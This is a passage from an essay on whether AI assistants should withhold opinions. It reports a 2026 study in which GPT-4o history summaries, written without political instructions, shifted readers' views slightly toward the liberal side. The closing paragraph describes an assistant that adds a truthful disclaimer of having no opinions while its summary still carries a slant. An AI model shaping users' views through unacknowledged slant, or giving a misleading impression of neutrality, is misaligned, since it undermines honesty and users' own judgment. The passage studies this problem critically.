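The case for reticence assumes that an assistant has little influence on people's opinions if it gives none of its own. *How latent and prompting biases in AI-generated historical narratives influence opinions* (Shu, Karell and colleagues, 2026) tested something close to this assumption. The study's 1,912 American participants read about the Seattle general strike of 1919 and the 1968 student protests that led to ethnic studies departments. Some read Wikipedia summaries, and others read factually accurate summaries by GPT-4o, which the researchers had asked to write as a historian and teacher, with no political instructions.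 Participants then gave their opinions on related issues, such as whether strikes are appropriate.

On a scale from 1 (extremely conservative) to 5 (extremely liberal), readers of Wikipedia averaged 3.47 and readers of the default AI summaries averaged 3.57. When the researchers gave GPT-4o a liberal outlook, readers averaged 3.67, so the default summaries had about half the effect of the intentionally liberal ones. Readers of summaries with a conservative outlook averaged 3.36.

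A tenth of a point is a small effect, equal to 0.14 standard deviations, compared with 0.36 for the open conversation in the eight-week experiment and 0.034 for the hidden slant. The designs are too different for a strict comparison. The history summaries may have had a larger effect than the hidden slant because Shu and colleagues asked for opinions immediately after people had read a text on the subject, while the users in the longer experiment had eight weeks of other things to think about. The history experiment also covered only two events and one model, now old, and it compared the AI summaries with Wikipedia, whose editors make choices too. When the researchers looked at liberals, moderates and conservatives separately, they couldn't detect an effect of the default summaries in any group.

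Withholding opinions would not have prevented the effect, however small it is, since GPT-4o didn't tell anyone what to think about strikes. An assistant could write the same summary, truthfully add that it doesn't give opinions on labour disputes, and leave readers thinking the summary contained none. To find the slant, someone would have to compare the text with other accounts, or put Stray's question to both sides by asking a union member and an employer whether the paragraph on Seattle includes their side of the strike.
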